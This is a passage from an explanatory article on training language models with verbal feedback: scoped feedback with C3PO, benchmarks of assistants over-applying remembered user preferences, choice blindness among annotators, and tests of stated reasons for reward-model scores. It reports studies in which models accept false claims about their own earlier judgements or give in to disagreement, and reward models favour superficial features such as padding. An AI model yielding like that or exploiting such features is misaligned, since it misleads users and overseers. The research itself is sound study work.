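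The method depends on the quality of the comments. If the reviewer in the example mistakenly called 10% of the wrong plans correct and concise, 24% of the plans the model wrote would be wrong. The model learns which responses receive praise, and these can contain errors that the reviewer doesn't notice. The equation also guarantees nothing about comments that never appeared in training. If no response in training received unmixed praise, the model would have to combine what it learned from partial praise, which might not work. Luo and colleagues expect it to work because image generators can draw unusual scenes by combining familiar captions.

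### What a number is still good for

A reward model can score any number of new responses without a person commenting on each one. Developers need this to pick the best of many candidates, as in the programming test, and to train on questions for which they have no feedback. A reward model also combines different qualities into one score. The score doesn't show how much redundancy counts as equal to a typo, but a system that has to choose between the two responses needs some way to make that trade-off. With a feedback-conditional policy, whoever writes the desired comment makes the trade-off.

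Reward models don't have to write critiques to score accurately, either. In Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a number averaged 68.7%, compared with 63.4% for RM-NLHF's 7-billion-parameter judge. Among larger models, RM-NLHF's 32-billion-parameter judge did better, averaging 73.0% compared with 71.8% for a number-only model with 70 billion parameters. These models had different training data and starting points, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which design is better. It is harder to find out why a number-only model made a mistake, although researchers have begun to generate explanations of what such models reward.

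Verbal feedback is also more like a numerical reward than it seems. Luo and colleagues show that their ideal policy maximises the log probability of the desired feedback, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The log probability acts as a reward function, and each comment has its own.

In principle, a developer could recover that reward by comparing the probability of a response with and without the comment. In the table, the comment makes a concise plan about 6.2 times as likely and a long-winded one about 0.77 times as likely. The first number is eight times the second, just as the concise plan was eight times as likely to receive the comment. DPO computes its reward from the same kind of ratio. A feedback-conditional policy that has learned the probabilities accurately enough could therefore rank responses as well as write them, with a different ranking for each comment.

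## Feedback applied where it was not meant

A user of a feedback-conditional policy has to start every new question with the comment they hope to give on the answer. Most people would rather correct an assistant once and have it remember. But people usually say what to change without saying in which situations. The scope of a piece of feedback is the set of situations it is meant for, and applying it outside that scope is over-generalisation.

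"No emojis when drafting emails to my boss" is clearer than most feedback because it specifies a task and a recipient. It is still unclear whether it also applies to text messages to the boss, or to emails to the boss's own boss. An assistant that stops using emojis with the user's friends has plainly applied it too broadly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that models often make this mistake when feedback is simply added to their prompts. They developed a training method, C3PO ("Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization"), to prevent it.

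### From one sentence to a training set

C3PO turns a single sentence into training data without further help from the user:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 categories of request, each slightly broader than the topic of the feedback.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes some requests that fall inside the scope and some "near-scope" requests that only resemble them.
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing public dataset.
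4. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all these requests without seeing it.
5. The same model then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Each revision becomes the preferred response in a comparison, and the original answer becomes the rejected one.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants specific Python coding questions answered with code and no explanation.

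| Type of request | Example | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Prefer the revised answer |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Keep the original answer |
| Unrelated | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Keep the original answer |

Without the near-scope requests, the model could learn to drop explanations whenever someone mentions Python.

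The loss has one term for each type of request:

total loss = DPO loss on in-scope comparisons + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope requests

The DPO loss makes the revised answers more likely relative to the original ones. The imitation loss is −log P(original answer | request), so it rises if the model becomes less likely to answer as it did before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂, which both had to be above zero, set how strongly the model should stick to its old behaviour. The researchers chose 0.2 for λ₁, and found that raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less while barely reducing over-generalisation.

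### The reward implied by a revision

C3PO always labels the revision as preferred, without anyone judging whether it is better. Stephan and colleagues show that such pairs nonetheless fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward that can be written down.

Suppose someone sees two answers to the same request, y and z, and knows that one is an original and the other a revision. Let original(y) be the probability that the model writes y at first, and revised(y) the probability that it writes y when revising. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y is the revision is

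revised(y) × original(z) / (revised(y) × original(z) + revised(z) × original(y))

Dividing the top and bottom by original(y) × original(z) turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward

R(y) = log(revised(y) / original(y))

An answer therefore earns a high reward if it is much more common among revisions than among originals. For example, suppose 60% of a model's original emails to the boss contain emojis, compared with 5% of its revisions. An email with emojis has a reward of log(0.05/0.60) = −2.5, and one without has a reward of log(0.95/0.40) = 0.9. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a 97% probability that the email without emojis is preferred.

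This reward covers everything that revising changes, including things the user never mentioned. The ideal result of DPO training is a model that writes y with a probability proportional to

original(y) × (revised(y) / original(y))^(1/β)

where β is the constant in DPO's reward. With β = 1, this is simply the revising model. Stephan and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If half of the original emails were short and 60% of the revisions were, the ideal model would write short emails 98% of the time, although the user complained only about emojis. Training for a single pass through the data, as the researchers did, probably stops well before this point. They did find that an even smaller β of 0.05 led to less adherence and more over-generalisation.

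The formula also shows why C3PO needs the imitation terms. The comparisons define a reward only for in-scope requests, so they contain no information about where the new behaviour should stop applying.

### One hundred pieces of feedback

The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, such as to use "lol" in text messages to friends. They wrote half of the feedback, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, learned from the feedback.

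They scored each answer by comparing it with the original model's answer to the same request. The score was 1 if only the new answer followed the feedback, −1 if only the original did, and 0 if there was no difference. For 14 of the pieces of feedback, simple rules could check the answers, and for the rest, GPT-4 rated them on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers averaged the scores for requests within the feedback's scope and the absolute values for requests outside it, where a change in either direction was unwanted.

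| Method | Change inside scope (higher is better) | Change outside scope (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training on revised answers, plus original answers outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope comparisons only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
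| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row included an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the model's behaviour still changed a lot elsewhere. C3PO had the best balance of the six methods. The paper's abstract gives its reduction in over-generalisation as 30%, but the averages in the table imply a larger one, from 0.50 to 0.15, which is 35 points, or 70% in relative terms. C3PO also lost about a sixth of the adherence inside the scope.

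DPO alone did surprisingly badly inside the scope, where it had the same comparisons as C3PO. Perhaps, without a constraint, the model drifted towards answers that exaggerated the side effects of revision, but this is a guess.

Taking absolute values also makes the scores outside the scope look worse than they are. If GPT-4 rated two pairs of equally good answers at +0.1 and −0.1, the average absolute value would be 0.1, not zero. Some of C3PO's remaining 0.15 may therefore be noise.

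Stephan and colleagues also briefly tried combining feedback. They trained a separate set of extra weights for each of two pieces of feedback, then added the sets together. Across ten such pairs, adherence and over-generalisation were almost the same as when the model learned each piece alone.

### A wrong guess, trained in

C3PO has no step for checking scope with the user. GPT-4 classifies requests as in-scope or near-scope, and training treats its labels as correct. If GPT-4 labels a request for an email to the company's chief executive as near-scope, the model learns to keep using emojis in such emails.

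The test could not have revealed such a mistake. GPT-4 had also written the fifth of the requests that the researchers held back for testing, and had sorted them in the same way, so the model would have scored well even if it sent emojis to the chief executive.

The feedback in the test also made GPT-4's job easier than it often would be in practice, because every piece was meant for certain contexts only. To write its half of the feedback, GPT-4 picked an effect, such as more detail, and a domain, such as emails to a particular colleague, and joined them with a word like "when". If someone just says "be more concise", GPT-4 has to make up the domain.

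A wrong guess about where feedback applies is harder to undo after training than in a prompt, because a user can delete a misleading line from a prompt, but a trained model needs more training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from language, distinguishes feedback that redirects a single attempt from feedback that changes a model's weights and so affects everything it does later. It would take little effort to show the user a few borderline requests before training and ask which ones they had in mind.

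### Jokes in a loan application

Mistral-7B is an old model, and the largest models of 2026 follow instructions far better. Many assistants now keep a memory of what users like and put it in the prompt, which resembles the first method in the table. Several recent tests have measured whether the newer models apply these remembered preferences too widely.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored profiles of invented users and asked them to write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official. Some stored preferences, like bold formatting, suited the message, but human annotators judged that others, like humour or a nickname, did not. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

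Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences and 86% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 distinguished between the two kinds best, but still applied 41% of the unsuitable ones. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so forgetting does not explain these errors. Within the same model family, versions that reasoned before answering applied more preferences of both kinds.

Explicitly instructing the models to leave out unsuitable preferences reduced the share of these they applied from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 53% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of suitable preferences applied fell by less than 4 points. GPT-5.2 still applied 22% of the unsuitable ones.

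*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on less obvious cases than jokes in a letter to a tax official. Each of its 1,227 test items presents the same user preference and request in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it should not. The models first chose among four prepared replies and then, separately, wrote their own.

| Model | Chose the reply based on the preference when it did not fit | Used the preference in both written answers | Both written answers suitable |
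|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models recognised the right reply fairly well but did much worse at writing one. A stricter prompt helped less than it had with formal letters. GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both answers 54% of the time, and both of its answers were suitable 27% of the time.

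The scoring was quite harsh because Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which the model hedged, for example by recommending one option for a user who is alone and another for a user with company. A real user might be happy with such an answer. But even if every excluded pair counted as a success, GPT-6 Astra's success rate with the standard prompt would be below 30%.

Some of the failures are also debatable. In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit at a market to buy coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. A language model judged this a failure because the advice ignored the user's limited credit. A friend who knew the user's tastes might well have given the same advice.

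### Deciding and answering at once

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) offers evidence on why a model would pick the right reply from a list and then write the wrong one. Jang, Jun and Lee asked four open models to label each stored preference as one to apply or suppress. In one condition the models only labeled the preferences, and in another they also had to answer the user's request afterwards. The table shows results on Yoon and colleagues' formal messages. Leakage is a score from 1 to 10 for how much an answer reflects preferences it should have left out.

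| Model | Unsuitable preferences rejected when only labelling | Rejected when it must also answer | Leakage when it simply answers | Leakage after a separate labelling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.1 |

To find out what had changed, the researchers measured a decision score for each preference:

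score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Telling the model that it would have to write an answer raised the scores of both suitable and unsuitable preferences before it began writing. For Qwen, scores rose by 1.26 on average, which multiplied the odds of "apply" by about 3.5. Telling the model to print a fixed sentence afterwards had almost no effect. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so they could still distinguish the two but had a lower threshold for applying a preference.

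This suggests two fixes. One is to subtract the average rise from each score before the model decides. With this change, Ministral 3 8B rejected 71% of unsuitable preferences, up from 15%. The other is to have the model label the preferences in a separate step and then give it the labels when it writes the answer, as in the last column.

The second fix worked less well in a test where users had only implied their preferences in earlier conversations, reducing leakage from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2. Most of what people tell an assistant is probably closer to this case than to a tidy list of preferences. The four models also had at most 31 billion parameters, so the largest models may not fail for the same reason.

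### What users think of being remembered

All of these tests rely on someone other than the user to judge when a preference applies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people instead compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair drew on memories of that person, and the other did not. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time. With an instruction to bring in personal details whenever possible, the split was 35% to 49%.

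The researchers chose questions for which memories had made a substantial difference, so everyday chats might give a different result. Also, when ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more personal answers are better.

Language models and ready-made reward models that judged the same pairs chose the answers with memories much more often than the users did. Training an assistant on these models' choices could therefore make over-generalisation worse. The researchers also trained a small reward model on the users' choices, with features such as whether an answer makes unwarranted personal assumptions. It predicted clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge.

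How an assistant stores and retrieves memories also matters. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from real conversations for *MemBubble* and asked open-ended questions on the same topics in different situations, where many answers would be reasonable. They measured how much ten answers to each question varied. Giving models the full conversation history barely changed the variety on average, but memory systems reduced it by 22% to 47%. A system that retrieved whole past conversations also reduced it, so summarising cannot be the only cause. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve entries even when they are completely irrelevant to the question, and that models then attend more to those entries than to the question.

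### "Get me the cheapest"

Suppose a traveller booking a holiday flight writes to an assistant, "get me the cheapest". She is paying for the ticket herself and can arrive at any time. A month later, she asks the same assistant for a flight to a client meeting that starts at 2 p.m., and this time her employer is paying. One flight costs $180, has one stop and lands at 1:15 p.m. Another costs $320, is nonstop and lands at 10 a.m.

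Her remark could have meant at least four things. The table shows under which of them the assistant should book the cheapest flight on later trips. The wedding has a fixed start time.

| What she meant | Another holiday | A wedding, at her own expense | The client meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest for this trip | No guidance | No guidance | No guidance |
| The cheapest when my arrival time is flexible | Cheapest | No guidance | No guidance |
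| The cheapest when I'm paying | Cheapest | Cheapest | No guidance |
| Always the cheapest | Cheapest | Cheapest | Cheapest |

Lin and colleagues' α, which balances the present choice against general preferences, covers the first and last rows but not the middle two. Peng and colleagues' two readings of silence, "irrelevant here" and "irrelevant always", also leave out the middle two. C3PO could represent any of the four rows, but GPT-4 would have to guess which one applies. If it guessed that the domain was "booking flights", it would include business trips in the in-scope requests it writes, and the model being trained would learn to book the $180 flight.

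Seeing her choose the $320 flight for the meeting would rule out only the last row. The meeting differs from the holiday both in who pays and in how much the arrival time matters, so we couldn't tell which of these led to her choice. The large red box and the small blue one raised the same problem, but with features of the boxes rather than of the situation. Her choice for the wedding would be more informative, because there she pays but can't be late.

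She could also have settled most of it at the start by adding a few words, such as "since I'm paying for this one". That would help later only if the assistant kept both her words and the circumstances. *HabitusMem* (2026) notes that ordinary memory entries don't record where a claim applies or whether it still holds, and stores each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and status. An entry such as "Asked for the cheapest flight for a holiday she was paying for, scope unknown" would be better here than "Likes cheap flights", because it would let the assistant notice that the new trip is different.

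The assistant could then ask, "Does price still come first when work is paying?" By Dong and colleagues' calculation, the question is worth asking only if the answer could change the booking. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts it as an error to ask a question the user has already answered, or to base a reply on an assumption about the user without flagging it. If she doesn't want to be asked, the assistant could suggest the $320 flight and say it has assumed arriving early matters more than price this time.

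The right booking may depend on more than her own preferences. *Memadapter* (2026) tests whether assistants apply a remembered preference outside its valid scope, and it counts other people's needs among the limits on that scope. Her employer might require staff to take the cheapest flight that arrives before the meeting. The assistant should then book the $180 flight, but not record the booking as evidence that she prefers cheap flights for work travel.

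## Whether stated reasons are accurate, and how to check them

The traveller might have said that she wanted the cheapest flight because she was paying for it herself. An assistant could understand this correctly, apply it only to trips she pays for, and still learn the wrong thing, because price may not be why she chose the flight. Perhaps she picked the flight at the top of the list and only then noticed that it was cheap. Methods that learn from stated reasons mostly assume that people know why they chose as they did, which psychologists have doubted for half a century.

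### Stockings, faces and jam

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people seldom observe what causes their choices, and that when asked for a reason, they infer a plausible one from general beliefs about such choices, which a stranger could do almost as well. In one of the paper's experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them named position as a reason, and they cited nonexistent differences between the stockings instead.

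This account also predicts that people's reports will be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing they expect to matter. A $200 difference in price meets both conditions, so the traveller's reasons are probably more accurate than the shoppers' were. Bold headings in a chatbot's answer may meet neither condition, so people may not report being influenced by them.

The stockings result is also weaker evidence against stated reasons than it seems. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and chooses at random because the pairs are identical. The fourth pair then wins half the time, while the first, which has to win three comparisons, wins one time in eight. The shopper would choose the last pair four times as often as the first without preferring the right-hand side. If she said "this pair felt softer than the last",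 her impression would be mistaken, but it may have been the reason for her choice.

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a more direct test. People looked at two photographs of faces, chose the more attractive one and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, they gave confident and detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. The result shows that a fluent, specific reason can come from looking at the option rather than from remembering the decision, but it doesn't show that the reasons people gave on ordinary trials were false.

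Asking people for reasons before they choose can change the preferences they report. For *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. The gap shows that the analysis changed the ratings, though agreement with experts is a debatable measure of how well people know their own taste.

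A reason may be worth learning even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose someone comparing two medical answers says she chose one for its accuracy, when its confident tone swayed her. If she found this out, she would probably still value accuracy but take back her choice. A system built to predict her next click should learn that tone sways her, while one built to give her answers she would approve of on reflection should learn that she values accuracy. A developer has to decide between these goals before calling her reason wrong.

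### Choice blindness among annotators

Wu, whose label-reversal experiments showed how reward models degrade, also tested for choice blindness in the task that produces those labels. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it, but on four trials per person it showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

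People objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer instead, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some participants who did not object to the swaps had probably noticed them. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task, perhaps because they blamed the website. The study also counted participants as not having noticed if they criticised the displayed answer without mentioning a swap. Some justifications fitted the answer the person had really chosen, so those participants retained something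 of their original decision.

The participants may also have cared little about many of these pairs. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. In an earlier study, when researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, people noticed more often, on 33–50% of trials. The 91% is a reason to be cautious about written justifications, because a person can write a usable one for the answer they rejected. It is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, since ordinary annotation involves no swap.

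The choices themselves may be unstable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no opinion until someone asks for one, and then construct it from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new majorities aren't necessarily better, since the remaining annotators may also hold different views from those removed. But the filtering pushed ratings in a particular direction, which shouldn't happen if inconsistency were only random noise.

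Wu suggests, among other remedies, having annotators state their criteria before they choose, so that they cannot invent them afterwards. Wilson and Schooler's students did something similar when rating jam, and their ratings changed. In Basu and colleagues' pilot, however, people made fewer mistakes when the questions also asked about features. The effect of asking for reasons may depend on whether people have to come up with them themselves, as the students did, or only pick from a short list.

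### Reasons written to fit a label

In Just and colleagues' method, a language model explains labels that people have already given. The model is told which answer won and has to find something good about it, much like a participant in a choice-blindness experiment who is handed the photograph they rejected and asked why they chose it.

A capable model can give good reasons for either answer. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use this ability in *From Weights to Words*, where they ask a model for a fixed number of reasons to choose each option in a pair. This works well for listing what might matter, but it also means that a good reason for the recorded label is no evidence that the label is right. If an annotator misclicks, the model will still produce a persuasive argument for the wrong label, and both will be used in training. Checking the final verdict would not catch this error, just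 as it does not catch flawed critiques that accompany correct verdicts.

Letting the model make the choice itself doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu had 15 language models judge 200 pairs, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In these tests, the models could still see the reasons they had written. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted significantly more false claims, although six still caught nearly all of them.

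Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give in less often. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reasons a model first gave were true, because a model may keep defending reasons it made up.

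### Comparing words with choices

One way to check reasons is to look at many choices and see which properties of the options go with winning. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, do this without deciding in advance which properties to look for:

1. A text-embedding model turns each of the two answers into a vector, and the method subtracts one vector from the other.
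2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns 32 features of these differences. On average, four are active for any pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't predict their activity.
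4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature goes with winning, for answers of equal length.

The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. The features alone predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. A few properties that people can read therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

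Few annotators would give some of these patterns as reasons for their choices. On LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher. Refusals had a win rate 31 points lower, and the votes against them often favoured toxic answers. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% improvement in safety without a loss in general performance. In effect, they trained on a considered standard instead of the recorded choices, although the standard was the developers' and not the voters'.

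The Community Alignment dataset includes reasons written by annotators, which the method does not use. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's reason matched any of the four active features. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. If about 41% of reasons match for something other than chance and a third of the rest match by chance, the total is roughly the observed 60% (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333).

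This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether the reasons are true. An active feature describes how the two answers differ, but it doesn't show why this annotator preferred one of them. Wu's participants would have passed whenever they praised something that was in the displayed answer. The test mainly rules out reasons that have nothing to do with the pair. Movva and colleagues also caution that their features only correlate with choices. For example, answers with headings might win votes because they tend to be better organised.

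A stricter check would follow one person over time. If the traveller always says she books on price, but takes the nonstop flight eight times out of ten when the cheaper one has a stop, her stated reason doesn't match her choices. Movva and colleagues estimate separate weights for individual annotators, which improved predictions of their later choices. Comparing those weights with the same people's explanations would be a natural next step.

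### Editing an answer to test a reason

An experiment could separate the effect of headings from that of organisation by changing one and keeping the other the same. This is hard to do with people, who remember the first version and get tired, but easier with a reward model, which has neither problem. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test explanations of a reward model's scores.

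Their system starts with two answers to the same question, one of which the reward model scores higher. A language model proposes a reason, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another model then makes two edits:

- It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise the score.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scored answer, which should lower the score.

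A reason passes if both scores move as predicted. He and colleagues also use the results to train an explainer. They first teach a small model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. Then they sample several explanations for each pair, test them all, and use DPO to make those that passed more likely than those that failed. The trained explainer can explain a new pair without any edits.

The table shows how often reasons passed both edits for three reward models, using 300 new pairs with three reasons each.

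| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating GPT-4o | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, also trained on edit results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

GPT-4o was told which answer had scored higher and wrote sensible explanations, but nearly two-thirds of them failed the test, which shows the weakness of reasons written after the label. Training on the edits helped with every reward model, and three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results. However, more than half of the explanations from the best explainer in the study still failed the test.

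The pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a useless reason would pass. If an irrelevant edit moved the score up or down at random, it would pass each half of the test 50% of the time and both halves 25% of the time. GPT-4o's reasons passed each half only 44–50% of the time. Many may have failed before any editing, because the system first checks that the behaviour is stronger in the higher-scored answer. Useless reasons could also pass more often than chance if the reward model favours longer answers, because adding almost anything would raise the score and removing it would lower it.

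The edits can also change more than they should. Two language models rated them above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what was intended, but at least one published example includes an extra change. To test whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that mention their source, the editor changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2, but some of that increase may be due to the corrected plural.

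A reason can pass the test and still be a bad reason. In another example, two responses tried to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is −1. One worked step by step to 24, and the other just gave 4. Both were wrong, and the reward model preferred the first. The reason "Provides a step-by-step explanation" passed both edits, so it accurately describes what the reward model responds to here, the appearance of worked steps.

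He and colleagues used such findings to improve reward models. They identified six suspect features that RM-Mistral favoured, including padding and needlessly formal wording, and added them to rejected answers in a training set so that a reward model would learn not to favour them. Training on this data raised RM-Mistral's score on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted edits account for 2.5 points of the gain. The edits' advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for Skywork.

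### Asking about what is still unclear

With a person, a system can do something it can't usefully do with a reward model, which is to ask another question. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, combine people's explanations with comparisons chosen to fill in what the explanations leave uncertain. In their main example, a person describes the driving route they want, and the system learns a weight for each of several concepts, such as speed, safety and scenery. It updates its beliefs with

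P(weights | comparisons, words) ∝ P(comparisons | weights) × P(weights | words)

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry model. For the second, a language model reads the person's instructions and explanations and proposes weights. In one version, it proposes a range for each weight, and the system treats anything outside the range as impossible. If the model misreads a remark and caps the weight on scenery too low, no number of scenic choices can correct the error. Another version treats weights as less likely the further they are from the model's proposals, so later choices can override a misleading explanation.

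The formula counts words and choices as separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable for an instruction given before the person has seen any routes. But a reason given after a choice may be partly a product of that choice, as it was for the people holding the wrong photograph. If someone picked a route carelessly and then justified it, the system would count the same mistake as two pieces of evidence.

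MAPLE ranks possible questions by how uncertain it is about the answer, then has a language model pick the first one on the list that the person seems able to answer. Suppose people can answer 60% of questions, and the language model correctly classifies 90% of the answerable ones and 80% of the others. According to Mahmud and colleagues' formula, checking up to five questions raises the chance of asking an answerable one from 60% to 86%. This matters for accuracy as well as comfort, because people who can't tell two options apart are the most likely to make up a reason. The researchers tested MAPLE in a grid world and on real road maps, and report that it learned faster and asked questions that people were better able to answer.

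Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reverse the direction of the explanation. Their robot tells the person what it is unsure about before the person chooses. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The system sorts the features of these demonstrations into three groups and sets its starting beliefs accordingly:

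| Feature | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|
| Taught well, such as distance to the laptop | What the demonstrations suggest |
| Taught poorly, such as distance to people | Completely open |
| Irrelevant, such as distance to an apple | Close to zero |

The robot then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should tell it most, which is usually a pair that differs on the poorly taught feature. It can add a message asking the person to focus on that feature. To interpret the answer, the system gives each feature j an attention level βⱼ in the Bradley-Terry formula:

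P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ βⱼwⱼφⱼ(A)) / (exp(Σ βⱼwⱼφⱼ(A)) + exp(Σ βⱼwⱼφⱼ(B)))

Here φⱼ is the value of a feature and wⱼ is its weight. Every feature has the same β unless there is a message, in which case β is zero for every feature the message doesn't mention. The person never has to work out afterwards why they made a choice, because the question already specifies the reason.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features. Compared with standard active learning, the corrected starting beliefs improved the reward of the chosen movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected two features.

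When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, people's answers improved performance for the first few questions and then made it worse. The answers didn't indicate how much that feature should matter relative to the others, and the squared weights in this system can't add up to more than 1. Suppose two features both deserve a weight of 0.7. If repeated questions about one of them raise its weight to 0.9, the other can't be more than 0.44, and the robot will treat the first as at least twice as important.

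Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions, with and without each component. Both the corrected beliefs and the messages significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two worked better together. Messages also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. However, people did not feel better able to express what the robot needed, and they did not clearly prefer having messages. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, which is a problem because the formula assumes that people ignore the rest.

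The study also tested the method under favorable conditions. The researchers told participants what should matter in the robot's task, as Peng and colleagues had done with their mushroom foragers, and gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features. In practice, the system has to detect these features from demonstrations. When it wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to ask for it again.

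### Showing people what the model inferred

A system can propose reasons and let people object, instead of asking people to produce their own. Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model write reasons for both options in many pairs, then condense these reasons into a few dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films. The model also judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and the researchers use these judgements to find a matching direction in text embedding space. A person's preferences are then represented by ten named weights.

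In two experiments with about 450 people each, participants made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. One group only chose. For the others, the screen showed three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love", or an equivalent scale for dilemmas. The system averages this feedback into a target for the weights and minimises

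loss on choices + (λ/2) × (size of weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from target)²

A larger μ gives more weight to people's words relative to their choices. The table shows the change in accuracy at predicting choices the model was not trained on, and how strongly people preferred the written profile that used their feedback over the one that didn't.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
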